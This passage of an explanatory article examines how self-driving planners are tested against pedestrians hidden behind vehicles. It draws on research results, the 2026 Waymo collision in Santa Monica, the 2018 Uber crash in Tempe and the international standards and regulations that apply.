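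These results show that a collision with a hidden vehicle is often avoidable, but not how often a real planner would avoid it, because Tan and colleagues did not test one. The car also appears able to respond before the hidden vehicle comes into view, so some of the six escapes may rely on knowledge that no driver would have.

### Hidden pedestrians in reconstructed streets

Both of these methods work with lists of objects, but *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested planners that drive from camera images. The researchers reconstructed streets in 3D from 140 recorded drives, then added a vehicle and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it.

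The 200 test scenes were divided equally among four ranges of time to collision: 1.10–1.15 s, 1.15–1.35 s, 1.35–1.60 s and 1.60–2.00 s. Time to collision is the time the car would take to reach the pedestrian's path if it kept its speed, measured from when the pedestrian first becomes visible. Each scene had a control with the same street and the same blocking vehicle but no pedestrian. A planner that brakes hard at every parked van does well in scenes with a pedestrian but badly in the controls.

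Luo and colleagues then trained three planners for five rounds, creating more examples in the time ranges where each planner failed most. The demonstrations came from a rule-based driver that slows down before the blocking vehicle whether or not anyone is there. The scores are out of 100:

| | AutoVLA, before → after | ReCogDrive, before → after | LAW, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids a collision | 26.1 → 57.9 | 39.0 → 76.5 | 96.7 → 79.1 |
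| Slows before the pedestrian appears | 10.0 → 57.5 | 29.7 → 63.1 | 100 → 87.2 |
| Brakes more once the pedestrian appears | 9.0 → 11.5 | 4.5 → 18.5 | 3.5 → 55.0 |
| Brakes needlessly in the control | 0 → 1.3 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 100 → 0.6 |
| Progress in the control | 75.1 → 91.4 | 88.4 → 73.3 | 11.3 → 87.2 |

Without the control scenes, the untrained LAW would have looked like by far the safest planner, even though it hardly moved. The controls mattered in training too. A version of ReCogDrive trained without them avoided 94.4% of collisions, but its progress in the control scenes fell to 22.4.

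AutoVLA and ReCogDrive improved mainly by slowing down in advance, and they still reacted weakly to the pedestrian. One would expect the opposite from planners that had learned to spot pedestrians sooner.

These scores come from open-loop tests, in which the planner proposes a path at fixed moments but doesn't control the car. When AutoVLA did control the car, the same training raised its rate of hitting pedestrians from 35.6% to 74.9%. Two more rounds of closed-loop training reduced the rate to 12.3%.

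ReCogDrive also drove a real car on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian. The car completed one of five runs without the safety driver having to brake before training, four of five after open-loop training, and two of five after further closed-loop training. In simulation, the closed-loop version was the best of the three, with a pedestrian collision rate of 4.9% compared with 9.8% for the open-loop version. Five runs per version are too few to establish that the closed-loop version is worse than the open-loop version on the road. Even the rise from one to four successes would happen by chance about one time in ten.

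### Which collisions were avoidable

Ma and colleagues checked whether the blocked view was to blame for collisions that disappear when the planner can see through obstacles. In 56 of 515 scenes, PDM-Closed collided only when its view was blocked. In 35 of those 56, a safe manoeuvre still existed after the road user appeared, but the planner missed it.

OnCue's escape search is generous, however, because it uses everyone's future movements. Ma and colleagues therefore delayed the car's response. A safe manoeuvre remained in 85% of the Reactive scenes after a delay of 0.3 s and in 78% after 0.5 s, so avoiding a collision in most of these scenes did not require superhuman reflexes.

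The Anticipatory label is less stable. When the reference car drove 20% more slowly, about half of the Anticipatory scenes with pedestrians and cyclists became Reactive. Whether a collision counts as avoidable after the road user appears therefore depends partly on the car's earlier speed, which the driver also chose.

The same is true of Luo and colleagues' pedestrian scenes. Under the stopping formula above, a car with 1.10 s to collision can stop in time from up to 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), and one with 2.0 s can stop from up to 18 m/s (65 km/h). To judge the planner from a test report, a reader needs the car's speed as well as the time to collision.

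### The collision in Santa Monica

A driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to the NTSB, five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane near an elementary school. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight, after she had crossed most of its width. She had minor injuries.

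Official descriptions of what hid the pedestrian differ. According to the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's own investigation on 28 January, she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB relied on video from the school and the car, which showed vehicles stopped in a queue. A test that hides pedestrians only behind parked cars would have missed this case.

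Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo doesn't name the model, but it is probably NIEON (short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which Waymo's Trent Victor presents. This imaginary driver is sober and always looking at the danger, with a response time fitted to real drivers who had their eyes on the road. Real drivers are sometimes tired or looking at a phone, so this is a stricter standard than the average driver.

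If the car and the model human both braked at 7 m/s², the car needed to start braking only about 0.3 s earlier to hit at 6 mph instead of 14 mph. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner, and the difference matters because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

But the comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. For a car that brakes at a constant rate, the distance needed to slow from 17 to 6 mph is also enough to stop completely from

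$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 m earlier. A car that stayed at 15 mph for those 12 m and braked from the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl. The estimate is rough, since the published speeds are rounded and the girl was moving, but it shows that a small change in approach speed mattered as much as the faster reaction. NHTSA is investigating the car's choice of speed, including whether it "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time and kept to the posted limits.

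Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November, mentions the January investigation without giving an outcome. It also reports that NHTSA has opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because cars passed school buses with flashing red lights after a software update that should have prevented this.

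### Simulating the mistakes of a real detector

A car's software can fail to detect someone even with a clear line of sight. OnCue's simulated planners detect a road user once part of it is in view, but a real detector may miss a half-hidden pedestrian, report the wrong position or misclassify the pedestrian. A perception error model adds such mistakes to a simulator's list of objects.

To build a model of a detector's errors, engineers run the real detector on recorded drives in which the true position of every road user is known. They match each detection to a true object and record any errors, along with conditions such as distance, weather and how much of the object was visible. They then fit probabilities to these records. During a simulation, the program uses the probabilities to draw errors for each road user at each step, and the planner receives the list of road users with those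 errors applied.

A fitted model can make errors more frequent for distant or half-hidden people and make them last for several frames, unlike the simple random noise in most of the earlier experiments. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, at ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in five particular frames in a row is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If a missed pedestrian has an 80% chance of being missed again in the next frame, the chance is $0.1 \times 0.8^4$, or about 4%. The average miss rate is the same, but these half-second gaps are about 4,000 times as common. At 50 km/h, the car covers 7 m during each gap.

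A planner that remembers a pedestrian for 0.2 s after losing sight of them would do well under independent misses but could fail badly under persistent ones.

Ordinary recordings contain few children running out between cars, so a model fitted to them has little data on the cases where its errors matter most. The true positions often come from the same car's sensors, so they omit anyone those sensors never detected. Engineers also have to refit the model whenever the detector changes.

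### The crash in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how persistent such errors can be. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber was testing hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Nothing hid her from the sensors, and the radar detected her 5.6 s before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted where an object would go from its type and its previous positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the software changed its mind about the type, it discarded the previous positions and started again. The NTSB's final report lists what happened:

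| Time before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | no prediction |
| 5.2 s | unknown object | nowhere |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | vehicle and unknown object by turns | nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | nowhere |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the left lane |
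| 1.5 s | unknown object | nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | into the car's path |

The software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have given her a goal. It gave goals only to pedestrians near crosswalks, because its designers had not considered people who cross elsewhere.

The software detected the danger 1.2 s before the impact but did nothing for another second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The car then began to slow only gradually, because the software did not use its strongest braking unless that could prevent the collision altogether. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

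The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 44.6 mph, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 s before the impact. By then it had been tracking her for more than three seconds, and a few consecutive positions would have shown that she was walking towards its lane.

After the crash, Uber kept the previous positions when an object's type changed, removed the pause and let braking build up four times as fast. At the new build-up rate, braking from 1.2 s before the impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, compared with about 35 mph at the old rate. Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through its new software and reported that the software would have recognised the woman 4.5 s before the impact and braked more than 4 s before it. This result is encouraging,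 but Uber already knew about this crash when it made the changes.

A simulator that gives the planner each road user's correct type and speed could not have revealed this fault. Adding small random errors in position would probably not have revealed it either, because the trouble started with the changes of type. A useful error model for this car would have had to reproduce those changes and how the software then handled the previous positions.

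The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* names the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture and its poor oversight of operators.

### What standards and regulators require

The Tempe car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards like this and like a view blocked by a van, in which every part works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. They have to choose and justify their own criteria, because the standard sets neither a maximum speed for passing a parked van nor an acceptable collision rate.

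The United Nations and European Union rules described here date from 2022 and 2023. Both bodies planned to extend them in 2026, so the current wording may differ.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h, only if nothing obstructs the view. Its guidance on cars that cut in describes a competent and careful human driver who takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk, another 0.75 s to begin braking and 0.6 s to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s². A collision that this driver would have avoided counts as preventable.

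The UN's model driver seems to react more slowly than Waymo's model human. At 17 mph, a car travels 8.7 m during the UN driver's 1.15 s delay. If the Waymo car braked at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 to 0.5 s, the girl in Santa Monica appeared 5 to 7 m ahead of it, so the UN's driver would have hit her before starting to brake. The UN didn't design its model for pedestrians, but the example shows how much the choice of model human can affect the verdict.

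To be approved under the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, a fully automated vehicle, such as a driverless shuttle, has to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions in the area where it operates. A child stepping out between cars near a school is foreseeable, but whether the vehicle can avoid hitting the child depends on its speed when the child appears.

Manufacturers may use simulation as part of the evidence if they show that the simulator is credible. They have to document what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its operators are qualified, and whether it suits the purpose. For tests with hidden road users, testers could stage some of the scenes on a track and compare when the simulated car and the real one first detect the pedestrian. Testers should also check whether the simulator ranks different versions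 of a planner in the same order as the track does, which the simulator and track trials of ReCogDrive did not.

In the United States, the NTSB noted in its report on Tempe that there were no federal safety standards for automated driving systems. It recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate safety self-assessments from companies, which were voluntary at the time. A 2021 order does require companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision under that order five days after it happened.
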